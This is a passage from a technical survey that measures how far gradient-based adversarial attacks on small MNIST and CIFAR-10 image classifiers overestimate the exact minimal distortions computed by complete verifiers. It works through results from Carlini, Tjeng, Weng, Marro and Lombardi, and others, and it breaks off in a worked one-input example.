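### Why the rows for all 90 cases understate the gap

The average improvement over the attack is 6.0% across all 90 cases and 11.6% across 38. The 90-case average is lower mostly because it includes searches that ran out of time before they could improve on the attack, so it is weak evidence that the attack lands closer to the minimum.

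Suppose the attack distance is 0.078 and the exact minimum is 0.069, an overestimate of 13%. The binary search then runs as follows:

| Query | Distance tested | Result | Smallest known distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | No adversarial example | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.0585 | No adversarial example | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.0683 | No adversarial example | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.0731 | Adversarial example | 0.0731 |

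Reluplex has to complete three proofs before the recorded distance changes. If it times out during any of them, the case counts as zero improvement in the average.

We can work out from the table of results that the average improvement was about 1.9% in the 52 unfinished L∞ cases and about 1.0% in the 84 unfinished L1 cases. We can learn little from these figures about how far the attack was from the minimum in those cases. But the recorded distance can never be below the exact minimum, so if every search had finished, the average improvement over all 90 cases would have been at least 6.0%.

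The 38 finished cases are also unrepresentative. The average attack distance is 0.042 for them and works out to about 0.078 for the 52 unfinished cases. Reluplex finished mainly where an adversarial example was close by, so it is unclear whether the attack does better or worse when the examples are farther away.

A MILP solver that runs out of time provides more useful information. Tjeng and Tedrake trained a network the same size as Carlini and colleagues' and computed exact L1 distances on it. The slowest search took more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours). But in each of the ten slowest searches, the best adversarial example found in the first 300 seconds had a distance less than 10% above the minimum.

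### 11.6% or 13%?

In their discussion of the results, Carlini and colleagues report that the attack is on average "within 11.6% of the ground truth" in L∞ and within 6.2% in L1, where the L1 figure comes from the adversarially trained network. In their conclusion, they report that it is often within 6.6% to 13% of optimal, but they don't explain the difference.

The two pairs of numbers agree if the "improvement" in the table is the percentage by which the exact distance is shorter than the attack's. If the exact distance is 11.6% shorter, the attack's distance is 1/(1 − 0.116) = 1.131 times the exact one, an overestimate of 13.1%. Likewise, a 6.2% improvement corresponds to a 6.6% overestimate. This reading is an inference, but it is very likely because both ends of the range match. It also fits the word "improvement", since the search starts from the attack's distance and shortens it.

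On this reading, the average overestimate for the 38 cases is at least 13%. That figure comes from converting the average reduction into an overestimate, and converting each case first and then averaging gives an equal or higher result. Suppose the search shortens the distance by 0% in one case and 40% in another. The average reduction is 20%, which converts to an overestimate of 25%, but the individual overestimates are 0% and 67%, which average 33%. The gap grows as the cases vary more.

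The ratio of the two average distances gives the lower figure of 10.5%. Carlini and colleagues print these averages to three decimals, so rounding alone could put the figure anywhere from about 8% to 13%. For these 38 cases, about 10% describes the attack's error in the average distance, which matters if the average is used to describe a network. For a typical percentage error on one image and target, 13% or slightly more is the better figure.

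### How much single cases vary

An average of this size could come from a steady error or from a mix of near-perfect and bad results. Individual cases suggest a mix. Carlini and colleagues report that in many instances the exact minimum was 30% or 40% below the best distance the attack found. The attack therefore overestimated the minimum by 43% to 67% in those cases. They attribute the gap to the attack settling in a local minimum.

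Such cases must still be a minority. The 38 reductions average 11.6%, and none can be negative, so at most 14 can be 30% or more. If 14 were that large, the attack's distortions on the other 24 must have been almost exactly minimal.

The errors also cluster by image. When the attack did badly on one target class, it often did badly on many of the other targets for the same image. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 38. The 38 cases come from at most ten images, and replacing two or three of those images might change the average noticeably.

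Clustering matters for untargeted distances too. Suppose the nearest 9 to some image is at an exact distance of 0.030 and the nearest 4 at 0.032, and the attack finds them at 0.040 and 0.033. Its errors on the two targets are 33% and 3%, but its untargeted error is only 10%, because its best result is 0.033 and the true minimum is 0.030. Running the attack on all nine targets and keeping the nearest result never gives a larger overestimate than the one for the closest class. If the attack fails on most targets of the same image, though, there may be no good result to make up for the bad ones.

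### A second comparison, on smaller networks

To test their fast lower bounds, Weng and colleagues listed both Carlini–Wagner and Reluplex distances for two small MNIST networks. They did not compute the attack's overestimate, but it can be calculated from their averages. They count the output layer, so their "2-layer" network has one hidden layer of 20 neurons and their "3-layer" network has two.

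Each average covers 100 correctly classified test images, with one target class per image. The target is the runner-up (the network's second most likely class), a random class, or the least likely class. The attack ran for 3,000 iterations.

| Hidden layers | Target class | Attack distance | Exact distance | Overestimate | Difference in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 | Runner-up | 0.0438 | 0.0415 | 5.8% | 0.6 |
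| One of 20 | Random | 0.0806 | 0.0777 | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| One of 20 | Least likely | 0.1224 | 0.1171 | 4.5% | 1.3 |
| Two of 20 | Runner-up | 0.0479 | 0.0423 | 13.0% | 1.4 |
| Two of 20 | Random | 0.0811 | 0.0682 | 18.9% | 3.3 |
| Two of 20 | Least likely | 0.1121 | 0.1045 | 7.3% | 1.9 |

Within each row, the attack and Reluplex distances share a network, a type of target and a stated sample of 100 images, so the comparison seems fair as described. The main doubt is whether any Reluplex searches timed out, which Weng and colleagues do not mention. On the larger network, Reluplex averaged 4.7 to 12.6 hours per image, depending on the target. If some searches stopped early and the average includes their last known distances, the attack overestimates the minimum by more than the table shows.

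These percentages are ratios of averages, so the comparable figure from Carlini and colleagues is 10.5%. The runner-up row for two hidden layers may be the closest match. Its exact average of 0.042 is near the 0.038 average of the 38 finished cases, which suggests that those cases also mostly had easy targets. The overestimates are then similar, 13.0% in that row and 10.5% in Carlini and colleagues, although the networks and images differ.

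The attack did clearly better on the network with one hidden layer, where its overestimate never exceeded 6%. These results are not enough to conclude that the overestimate grows with depth, because the network with three hidden layers falls in the middle of the range and each depth is represented by a single network. The overestimate also doesn't rise steadily with distance. On the network with two hidden layers, it is highest for random targets and lowest for the least likely targets, which are the furthest away.

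In the rows for random targets, the attack also ranks two networks in the wrong order. The exact average distance is 12% lower for the network with two hidden layers than for the other network (0.0682 against 0.0777), but the attack's average is slightly higher (0.0811 against 0.0806). A reader with only the attack distances would have called the two networks equally robust.

### L1 and L2

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack in L1 and L∞, although it was designed for L2. L∞ is an awkward norm for gradient descent, so some of the measured gap may come from the change of norm. The attack could be closer to the minimum in L2, but we can't confirm this from these two studies because Reluplex provided no exact L2 distances.

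Weng and colleagues' lower bounds limit how much the attack can overestimate the minimal L2 distortion. The exact average cannot be below the average of a proven lower bound, so the ratio of the average attack distance to that bound gives the largest possible overestimate. With one hidden layer and runner-up targets, the average L2 attack distance is 0.647 and the best lower bound is 0.564, so the attack is at most 15% too high on average. The limit is 30% for random targets and 41% for the least likely ones. With two hidden layers, the corresponding limits are 51%, 73% and 82%.

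The true L2 overestimates are probably much smaller, because lower bounds from incomplete verifiers tend to be loose.

In the later version of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues used their MILP verifier to compute exact L2 and L1 distances for these two networks, with the same trained weights. They published the averages over 100 samples in a bar chart, which is too coarse to measure a gap that may be only a few per cent. A proper comparison would need the underlying numbers and confirmation that the images and target classes were the same as Weng and colleagues'.

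A further obstacle for L1 is that Weng and colleagues used EAD, which penalises a mixture of L1 and L2 distance, instead of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Even with exact L1 values, the comparison would therefore evaluate EAD. Tjeng and Tedrake used a MILP solver to find exact L1 minima on a network with 72 hidden neurons, a size at which Reluplex finished only six of 90 cases, so the missing experiment is feasible. It would require running the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same network, images and targets.

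## How do other attacks compare, and does running several together close the gap?

Running several attacks on each image and keeping the nearest adversarial example closes most of the gap. On small MNIST networks, the best single attack overestimates the minimal L∞ distortion by 11% on average, while a pool of seven overestimates it by 4%. On small CIFAR-10 networks, the figures are 6% and 2%. These figures come from Marro and Lombardi, who computed exact distances for far more images than the two studies of the Carlini–Wagner attack. They published the distances and the adversarial examples as the UG100 dataset.

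### The UG100 dataset

Marro and Lombardi drew about 2,300 test images at random from each dataset, in nearly equal numbers per class. They trained nine networks on each dataset, using three architectures and three training methods. The methods were ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial training with an added penalty and pruning, which leave fewer unstable ReLUs for the solver.

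| Architecture | Hidden layers | ReLUs | Parameters | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | One fully connected | 100 | 79,510 | 95.9% |
| MNIST B | One convolutional | 256 | 2,674 | 89.6% |
| MNIST C | One convolutional | 288 | 3,098 | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 A | One convolutional | 1,800 | 18,234 | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10 B | One convolutional | 980 | 11,330 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 C | Two convolutional | 464 | 1,922 | 47.9% |

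A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions in the image, so it can have many ReLUs but few parameters. The CIFAR-10 networks classify only about half the test images correctly. The comparison is still valid because the distance to the decision boundary is also defined for misclassified images.

The seven attacks, all untargeted, are BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, Brendel–Bethge, DeepFool, FGSM and uniform noise, which adds random values to the pixels. Some normally return the last adversarial example they reach, so Marro and Lombardi changed them to return the closest one. They ran the attacks with "strong" settings, which use a lot of computation to get closer to the minimum, and with faster "balanced" settings.

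They then computed the exact distances with MIPVerify. To shorten each search, they limited it to distances up to 1.05 times the one the attacks had found. If numerical differences kept the solver from finding any solution, they raised this factor to as much as 2. They gave the solver two minutes per case at first, then up to two hours if it had not yet proved its solution minimal. The absolute tolerance was 0.00001, a hundredth of the precision at which Carlini and colleagues stopped their search.

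After Marro and Lombardi removed the images on which the solver crashed, 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images remained. With nine networks per dataset, there were about 40,600 image-network pairs. The results exclude pairs without a proven minimum, which made up 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. In the published plots, no attack distance is below the exact distance, as expected if the solver worked correctly.

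The strong attacks, the solver and the test runs took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or a little over one core-hour per pair. The whole job would take 39 days on one of the cluster's 48-core machines. Marro and Lombardi also spent about four months looking for networks that were accurate enough but small enough for the solver, and three months tuning the strong attacks by hand. The balanced attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card.

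### Single attacks

The table gives the average overestimate of each attack in per cent, over the nine networks for each dataset.

| Attack | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| PGD | 11.0 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5 | 22.6 | 10.7 | 17.4 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5 | 18.7 | 508.7 | 50.6 |
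| DeepFool | 21.6 | 21.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| FGSM | 44.4 | 44.4 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Uniform noise | 414.5 | 521.6 | 1,206.8 | 1,617.7 |
| All seven | 4.1 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Marro and Lombardi give a ± figure with each average, such as 10.9 ± 4.4 for BIM on MNIST with strong settings. They also list the pool's result for each of the nine networks, and the standard deviation of those results matches the pool's ± figure. So the ± shows how much results differ between networks, not the margin of error or how much the overestimate varies between images. For example, the pool's 4.1 ± 2.0 on MNIST is an average over networks whose results range from 1.5% to 8.8%, and the highest result is from an adversarially trained network.

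The 17.5% for the Carlini–Wagner attack is near the top of the 4% to 19% range from the two earlier studies. We can't conclude that the attack did worse here, because six of the nine networks had some form of adversarial training, the attacks were untargeted, and Marro and Lombardi wrote their own version of the program. They report results for individual attacks only as averages over all nine networks, so we can't separate out the normally trained ones.

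The ranking of attacks depends heavily on the dataset. BIM and PGD are the best single attacks on MNIST but overestimate the minimal distance by about 20% on CIFAR-10, where DeepFool rises from fifth place to first. Marro and Lombardi don't explain the change. One possible reason is that distances are shorter on CIFAR-10, so fewer ReLUs are likely to change state before the decision boundary and DeepFool's linear approximation should be more accurate. The study can't confirm this, because the architectures and attack settings also differ between the datasets.

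Extra computation helps some attacks much more than others. On MNIST, the strong settings reduce PGD's overestimate from 16.2% to 11.0%, but BIM's only from 11.7% to 10.9%. DeepFool has the same settings in both groups, so its results don't change. It also needs the least computation to give a fair estimate. When Marro and Lombardi limited several attacks to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 runs of the network per image, DeepFool gave adequate results after very few runs. They left the Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge attacks out of this test.

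### Why Brendel–Bethge did worse with more computation

On CIFAR-10, the Brendel–Bethge attack overestimates the minimal distortion by 51% with the balanced settings and by 509% with the strong ones, although the strong settings allow 5,000 steps instead of 200. Marro and Lombardi don't explain this, but the step size is a likely cause. The strong settings appear to start with a step limit of 0.00001 and the balanced ones with 0.001. Both reduce the limit by a quarter after every 50 steps.

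With an initial limit of $r$, the total distance the attack can travel is at most

$$50r\,(1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots) = 200r$$

however many steps it takes. For the strong settings this is 0.002. The balanced settings stop after four blocks of 50 steps, which gives about $137r$, or 0.137. The balanced attack can therefore travel almost 70 times as far, in whatever units the program measures its steps. Such small steps would often leave the attack close to its starting point, here a noisy image that can be far from the original.

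BIM's results fit the same explanation. BIM found an adversarial example in 92% of cases with the strong CIFAR-10 settings and in 100% with the balanced settings. It starts at the original image, and 5,000 steps of 0.00001 can change a pixel by at most 0.05, so it would fail on every image whose nearest adversarial example is farther away than that.

### What each attack adds to the pool

The pool's distance for an image is the smallest one that any of its attacks found, so adding an attack can never make the result worse. An added attack helps only on images where it finds a smaller distance than all the others. The next table gives the pool's overestimate in per cent, with strong settings, after removing one attack at a time.

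| Attack removed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.09 | 2.21 |
| BIM | 4.35 | 2.21 |
| PGD | 4.26 | 2.50 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.65 | 3.83 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 6.76 | 2.54 |
| DeepFool | 4.33 | 4.02 |
| FGSM | 4.09 | 2.21 |
| Uniform noise | 4.09 | 2.21 |

On MNIST, Brendel–Bethge is only the fourth-best attack on its own, but removing it from the pool worsens the combined result the most. It lands within one grey level (1/255) of the exact distance on 59% of images, more than any other single attack, but its average gap is 18.5%, so it must be far off on many of the rest. The pool keeps the smallest distortion found for each image, so it retains Brendel–Bethge's good results and replaces its poor ones when another attack does better.

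BIM and PGD are the two best single attacks on MNIST, but removing either one from the pool has little effect because they run almost the same loop and each can replace the other. FGSM and uniform noise add almost nothing to the pool on either dataset.

On CIFAR-10, the pool overestimates the minimal distortion by 2.2% with the strong settings, even though the Brendel–Bethge attack failed there, and by 2.0% with the balanced settings, where that attack worked better. Removing Brendel–Bethge from the balanced pool doubles the overestimate to 4.1%.

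A few well-chosen attacks do nearly as well as all seven. On MNIST with strong settings, PGD alone overestimates the minimal distortion by 11.0%. Adding Carlini–Wagner reduces the overestimate to 8.0%, and adding Brendel–Bethge reduces it to 4.7%. The other four attacks together reduce it by only another 0.6 percentage points. Marro and Lombardi chose the pool of each size whose error was most predictable, so another pair might have come closer to the minimum. BIM and Brendel–Bethge reach 6.1% even with the faster balanced settings.

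*Less is more* reports a similar result for AutoAttack, a sequence of attacks that researchers often use to test defences. Shortened sequences often do about as well as the full one with much less computation. But the study compares them with the full sequence rather than with exact distances, so adversarial examples that the full sequence misses don't affect the comparison.

The strong pool is within one grey level of the exact distance in 80% of MNIST cases and 98% of CIFAR-10 cases. One grey level is a lenient standard for CIFAR-10 because the distances there are short. FGSM also meets it in 69% of the CIFAR-10 cases, even though it overestimates the distance by 32% on average.

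### Correcting the attack distance

Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line between attack distance and exact distance for each network to see how predictable the overestimate is, and so how well it can be corrected. For the strong pool, R², the share of the variation in one distance that the line accounts for, averages 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10.

An attack's distances can correlate strongly with the exact minimal distances even when they are far too large. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise overestimates the minimal distances by more than 1,200%, yet its R² is 0.91, close to the 0.93 of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which overestimates them by 10.7%. Images farther from the decision boundary need both more noise and a larger minimal change, so even a crude attack can rank images in roughly the right order.

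With an R² of 0.992, the typical error left after fitting the line is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, or about 9%, of the standard deviation of the exact distances. If the exact distances averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, that error would be about 0.0027, which is 5% of the average distance even though R² is within 1% of a perfect fit. The correction removes the average bias, but the distance for a single image can still be off by about as much as the pool's average overestimate.

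The corrected distance is also no longer an upper bound on the minimum. For example, if the line corrects an attack distance of 0.050 to 0.048, the minimum may be 0.049.

Marro and Lombardi also tried quantile regression, which fits a line so that a chosen share of the exact distances falls below it. They wanted it for a defence called Counter-Attack, which attacks each incoming image and flags it if the estimated distance to the decision boundary is within a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.050 and the attack finds an adversarial example at 0.053. Without a correction, the defence accepts the image. If the line for the 1% quantile puts the distance at 0.049, the defence flags it. A low quantile therefore lets fewer vulnerable images through but causes more false alarms.

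To test the method, they fitted lines for the 1%, 50% and 99% quantiles on four fifths of the images for each network and checked them on the remaining fifth. They did this five times. The 50% lines were accurate, and so were nearly all the 1% lines. In 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack settings, between 0.9% and 1.3% of the exact distances fell below the 1% line, and in the remaining combination 4.1% did.

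The 99% lines, which should lie above 99% of the exact distances, were less reliable. With the strong settings, they lay above about 98% of the exact distances on the MNIST B networks and 94% to 99% on MNIST C, but only 90% to 96% on MNIST A.

The largest misses are on the architecture where the pool comes closest to the minimum, overestimating it by 1.5% to 2.5%. Marro and Lombardi don't explain this, but it may be because the pool finds the exact minimum for many images. The attack and exact distances would then be equal for those images, so the 99% line would have to run very close to all of their points, and a tiny shift in the line would leave many of them on the wrong side.

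If so, the misses are mostly very small and do little harm. Either way, anyone who needs an upper limit can use the attack distance instead of the 99% line. The 1% line is more useful because it estimates how much closer an undiscovered adversarial example might be, but the estimate is not a proof, and fitting the line requires exact distances for that network.

### Other sources of exact distances

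Marro and Lombardi released UG100's networks along with the exact distances, so others can test a new attack without repeating the solver's work. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) provide a second set of verified values in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They took 12 fully connected MNIST networks that are common in verification research and used a complete verifier to estimate each image's critical ε, the largest L∞ perturbation for which the network provably still classifies the image correctly.

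The critical ε is slightly smaller than the exact minimal distortion, because Bosman and colleagues test only a fixed grid of values. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.002 and the critical ε is 0.038. The verifier has proved that there is no adversarial example within 0.038 and found one within 0.040, so the minimum is between the two. If the minimum is 0.040, an attack that found it exactly would appear to overestimate it by 5%. Time-outs widen the interval. Measuring an overestimate of 2% to 4% this way requires grid steps much smaller than that overestimate.

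On 11 of the 12 networks, the critical ε values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most images have a small value and a few have a much larger one. Those few robust images strongly affect a network's overestimate if it is calculated as a ratio of average distances, which is how Marro and Lombardi appear to calculate it.

Bosman and colleagues also found that images with a large critical ε on one network tend to have a large one on others. But some images that are easy to attack on one network need a considerably larger change on another, and the resulting adversarial examples often belong to different classes. Exact distances for one network therefore can't replace those for another, even on the same images.

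## How often does PGD miss an adversarial example that exists within a fixed budget?

On small ReLU networks where a verifier could determine whether nearly every image had an adversarial example within a fixed perturbation budget ε, PGD failed to find one for between 7% and about two thirds of the images that had one. Researchers often measure robustness as accuracy at a fixed ε rather than as an average distance. PGD then only has to find any adversarial example within ε, even if it isn't the closest, and an image counts as robust if PGD finds none.

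### From overestimate to missed images

Suppose an attack always finds an adversarial example at a distortion 5% above the exact minimum, and the budget is 0.1. If an image's minimum is 0.06, the attack finds an example at 0.063, which is within the budget. If the minimum is 0.097, the attack finds one at about 0.102, so the image is wrongly counted as robust. The attack misses exactly the images whose minimum lies between 0.1/1.05 ≈ 0.0952 and 0.1.

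In general, an attack that overestimates the minimum $d$ by a fraction $r$ misses an image when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+r} < d \le \varepsilon$$

The number of missed images depends on how many minima fall in this range. If the minima of 100 attackable images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the attack whose distortions are 5% too high misses about five of them. If 40 of the minima lie between 0.0952 and 0.1, it misses 40. A large error doesn't always cause a miss. An attack that finds a distortion of 0.06 for an image with a minimum of 0.03 is 100% too high, but it still succeeds at a budget of 0.1.

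We can't calculate the share of images an attack misses from its average overestimate without knowing how the exact minimal distances are distributed. UG100, Marro and Lombardi's dataset, contains the exact distance and the attack distance for each image, so anyone can choose a budget and count the images whose exact distance is within it but whose attack distance is not.

### PGD and a complete verifier on the same images

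Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD directly with an exact verifier at fixed L∞ budgets. They report the adversarial error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after a change within the budget. The table covers one convolutional architecture with 4,804 ReLUs, trained on MNIST with a certified method four times, once for each budget. The verifier determined whether an adversarial example existed within the budget for every image. The last column is calculated from their figures.

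| Budget ε | Misclassified unaltered | Adversarial error, PGD | Adversarial error, exact | Attackable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The calculation leaves out images that the network already gets wrong, because they need no attack. At ε = 0.4, 22.85% of the test images are classified correctly but have an adversarial example within the budget. PGD found one for 13.09% of the test images and missed the other 9.76%, so it failed on 43% of the images it could have attacked successfully. Dividing by the whole adversarial error, which also counts the images the network already gets wrong, would give 20%.

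These misses also inflate reported accuracy by very different amounts from row to row. At ε = 0.1, PGD missed 27 of 249 attackable images, which would make the reported accuracy only 0.27 percentage points too high. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976 of 2,285, so a network with a true adversarial accuracy of 51% would appear to have 61%.

Part of the rise from 11% to 43% may come from differences between the networks, since each row is a different network trained for its own budget. Tjeng and colleagues also don't state how many steps or restarts PGD used for these figures, so part of the rise may come from an attack that was too short for the larger budgets.

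We also cannot tell how far above the minimum PGD's distortions would have to be for it to miss 43% of the attackable images. If the minima of those images were spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, an attack that overestimated every minimum by the same percentage would have to overestimate by 75%. If the number of attackable images grew with the fifth power of the budget, so that most minima were near 0.4, an overestimate of 12% would be enough.

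On all their other networks except the adversarially trained one with two layers of 200, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images without determining whether they were attackable. The figures in the next table are again calculated. The lower figure assumes that all of these images are robust, and the higher one that all are attackable.

| Network and training | Data and budget | Attackable images PGD missed |
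|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.1 | 7–8% |
| Large convolutional, certified | MNIST, 0.3 | 34% |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 12% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 3–50% |
| One layer of 500, certified | MNIST, 0.1 | 28–72% |
| Small convolutional, certified | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 15–18% |
| Residual, certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18–23% |

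The range of 3% to 50% is too wide to be useful because, on that network, the solver did not settle 3% of the test images, almost as many as it proved attackable. Images that take the solver a long time may also differ from the rest, so neither end of the range is a good estimate.

PGD's misses can also distort comparisons between networks. At ε = 0.3, the large convolutional network's adversarial error is 3.0 percentage points lower than the small one's when measured with PGD, but about 1.6 points lower when computed exactly. Roughly half of the apparent advantage therefore comes from PGD missing more adversarial examples on the large network.

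### Success falls as the minimum approaches the budget

If PGD behaved as though it overestimated the minimal distortion by a small, steady amount, it would fail only on images whose minimal distortion is just below ε. Tjeng and colleagues tested this on the four small convolutional networks from the first table. They sorted the attackable MNIST images into 0.01-wide bins by exact minimal distortion and ran PGD once per image from a random starting point.

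PGD succeeded on nearly all images whose minimal adversarial distortion was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the budget. Tjeng and colleagues expected this, because a smaller minimum usually leaves more adversarial examples within the budget and more starting points from which PGD reaches one. An image with a minimum of 0.39 at a budget of 0.4 may have only a small region of adversarial examples, near the edge of the allowed range.

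PGD's success rate also differed between networks for images with the same exact minimal distortion. When that distortion was well below both budgets, PGD succeeded more often on the network trained for the smaller budget. A constant overestimate of the minimal distortion can't explain this, since PGD would then succeed on all of these images. But the budget and the training changed together, so the test doesn't show which made the attack harder.

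Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many minimal adversarial distortions as possible lie just inside the budget. The network would look robust to PGD even though most of its images had an adversarial example within ε.

### The missed share depends on the attack's settings

One run from a random start is a weak form of PGD. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) attacked some of the same networks with five random starts. They then changed how PGD computes gradients and chooses starting points, and tried these changes on the images where plain PGD had failed.

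One of their targets was the publicly released large convolutional network for MNIST at ε = 0.3. Combining their results with Tjeng and colleagues' exact values gives this comparison:

| Attack | Adversarial error found | Attackable images missed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, Tjeng and colleagues | 19.70% | 34% |
| PGD, five starts | 21.04% | 24% |
| PGD, five starts, with corrections | 22.65% | 11–12% |
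| Complete verifier | 24.12–24.19% | – |

Every row uses the same network weights, so the fall from 34% to about 11% must come from the attack. On the residual CIFAR-10 network, five starts alone gave an adversarial error of 76.51%, no better than the 76.52% from Tjeng and colleagues' PGD. The corrections raised the error to 77.14%, which reduced the missed share from 18–23% to 3–10%.

A weak attack may also explain much of the 43% miss rate at ε = 0.4. Lee and Chandrakasan retrained that network with the same published code and nearly all the same settings, then used the verifier to compute its exact adversarial error, which was 47.60%. PGD with five starts found 45.04%, a gap of 2.6 percentage points instead of 9.8. They don't report the retrained network's error on unaltered images, but if it was near the original's 26%, PGD missed about 12% of the attackable images. The attack may not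 account for the whole difference, because the retrained network is not identical to the original.

Putting more effort into the attack doesn't guarantee that PGD will miss only a small share of adversarial examples. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) used the same small convolutional architecture but trained it adversarially with PGD. To make the networks easier to verify, they removed small weights and rarely needed ReLUs, and added a penalty on unstable ReLUs. They then tested each network with a 40-step PGD attack and with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, limited to two minutes per image.

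At ε = 0.3, their MNIST network classified 97.33% of the test images correctly without an attack and 92.05% under PGD, but the verifier could prove only 80.68% robust. The verifier timed out on 1.02%, so between 15.6% and 16.7% of the test images were classified correctly but had an adversarial example within the budget. PGD found adversarial examples for only 5.3% of the test images, so it missed about two thirds of those that had one. At ε = 0.1, it missed 17% to 18%.

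On the certified network with this architecture, Tjeng and colleagues' PGD missed only 21% at ε = 0.3. PGD may have done so much worse on Xiao and colleagues' network because that network was trained against it, but the attack settings may also have differed.

When a paper reports only PGD accuracy and verified accuracy, the gap between them can include time-outs as well as adversarial examples that PGD missed. Xiao and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one with a penalty on unstable ReLUs and one without. The penalty lowered PGD accuracy from 31.28% to 26.78% but raised verified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%. They attribute most of that increase to the solver finishing on far more images within its time limit. The gap of 24 percentage points on the network without the penalty therefore comes mostly from time-outs, and only a small part of it may be adversarial examples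 that PGD missed.

The verifier has to finish, which also limits which networks appear in such comparisons. Xiao and colleagues gave a solver an hour for each of the first 100 test images on an MNIST network that was adversarially trained without measures to make verification easier. The solver proved 19 of the images robust at ε = 0.1. Reliable figures for how often PGD misses an adversarial example come mostly from networks whose training made verification easy, by design or by accident, and PGD may do better or worse on others.

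All these counts date from 2018 to 2020 and use PGD alone. None includes AutoAttack or a pool like Marro and Lombardi's.

### Binarized networks

In a binarized network, each weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1 instead of applying a ReLU. A verifier can therefore treat the whole network as a logic problem, without the rounding errors that affect verifiers for ReLU networks. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents a verifier that typically solved each image in less than a hundredth of a second. This made it possible to measure exact adversarial accuracy on whole test sets with almost no time-outs.

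The table gives the accuracy of four MNIST networks at a test budget of 0.1, where the PGD attack ran for 100 steps. The networks are two convolutional architectures, each trained with PGD once at a budget of 0.1 and once at 0.3. The last column is calculated from the other columns.

| Network | Training budget | Unaltered images | PGD accuracy | Verified accuracy | Attackable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
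| Small | 0.1 | 97.44% | 93.47% | 89.29% | 51% |
| Small | 0.3 | 94.31% | 91.74% | 90.24% | 37% |
| Large | 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 66% |
| Large | 0.3 | 96.36% | 94.82% | 93.71% | 42% |

For both architectures, the larger training budget lowered PGD accuracy and raised verified accuracy. Anyone who chose between the two networks by PGD accuracy would have picked the less robust one. The same happened with the large architecture on CIFAR-10, but both accuracies rose with the small one. Jia and Rinard report a single run for each setting, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

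The reversal appears in the rows for the small network. Training with the larger budget lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.1 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of attackable images by 4.1 points, from 8.15% to 4.07%, so the network improved overall. PGD had found only about half of the attackable images on the network trained with the smaller budget, and the share of images it successfully attacked fell by just 1.4 points. Measured by PGD, the network therefore appeared to get worse overall.

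On the large network trained at 0.1, PGD accuracy at a budget of 0.2 is 92.56%, still higher than the verified accuracy of 91.68% at 0.1. Even with twice the budget, PGD found fewer attackable images than exist within 0.1. An attack that overestimated the minimal distortion by the same percentage on every image would have to overestimate it by more than 100% to miss this many.

That is far worse than the average of 11% to 16% that Marro and Lombardi measured for PGD on small MNIST networks with ReLUs, and binarization probably explains much of the difference. A binarized neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1, and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so PGD has to use the gradient of a smooth substitute.

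The choice of substitute matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Jia and Rinard replaced a common substitute with one they tuned during training to make PGD as successful as possible. Accuracy under PGD rose from 22.79% to 24.69%, while verified accuracy rose from 11.13% to 20.08%. The share of attackable images that PGD missed fell from 48% to 31%, but both the network and the attack had changed.

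Jia and Rinard's networks also round each pixel to a few widely spaced levels before using it. On MNIST the levels are 0.61 apart, so a black pixel must brighten by at least 0.305 before it affects the output. A ReLU network has no such steps, and its gradients are exact within each linear region.

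## Why do gradient attacks stop short of the minimum?

A gradient describes only how the network behaves near the current point, so an attack that follows it may reach an adversarial example that isn't the closest one. Some failures have simpler causes, such as too few steps or gradients that round to zero. Correcting for these narrows the gap to the exact results but doesn't close it.

### Descent on the one-input example

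The one-input classifier solved by hand has the margin

$$m(x) = 1.8 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.3 - x)$$

and misclassifies $x$ when $m(x) \le 0$. The original input is 0.4, and the nearest adversarial example is 0.1, at a distance of 0.3.

| $x$ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
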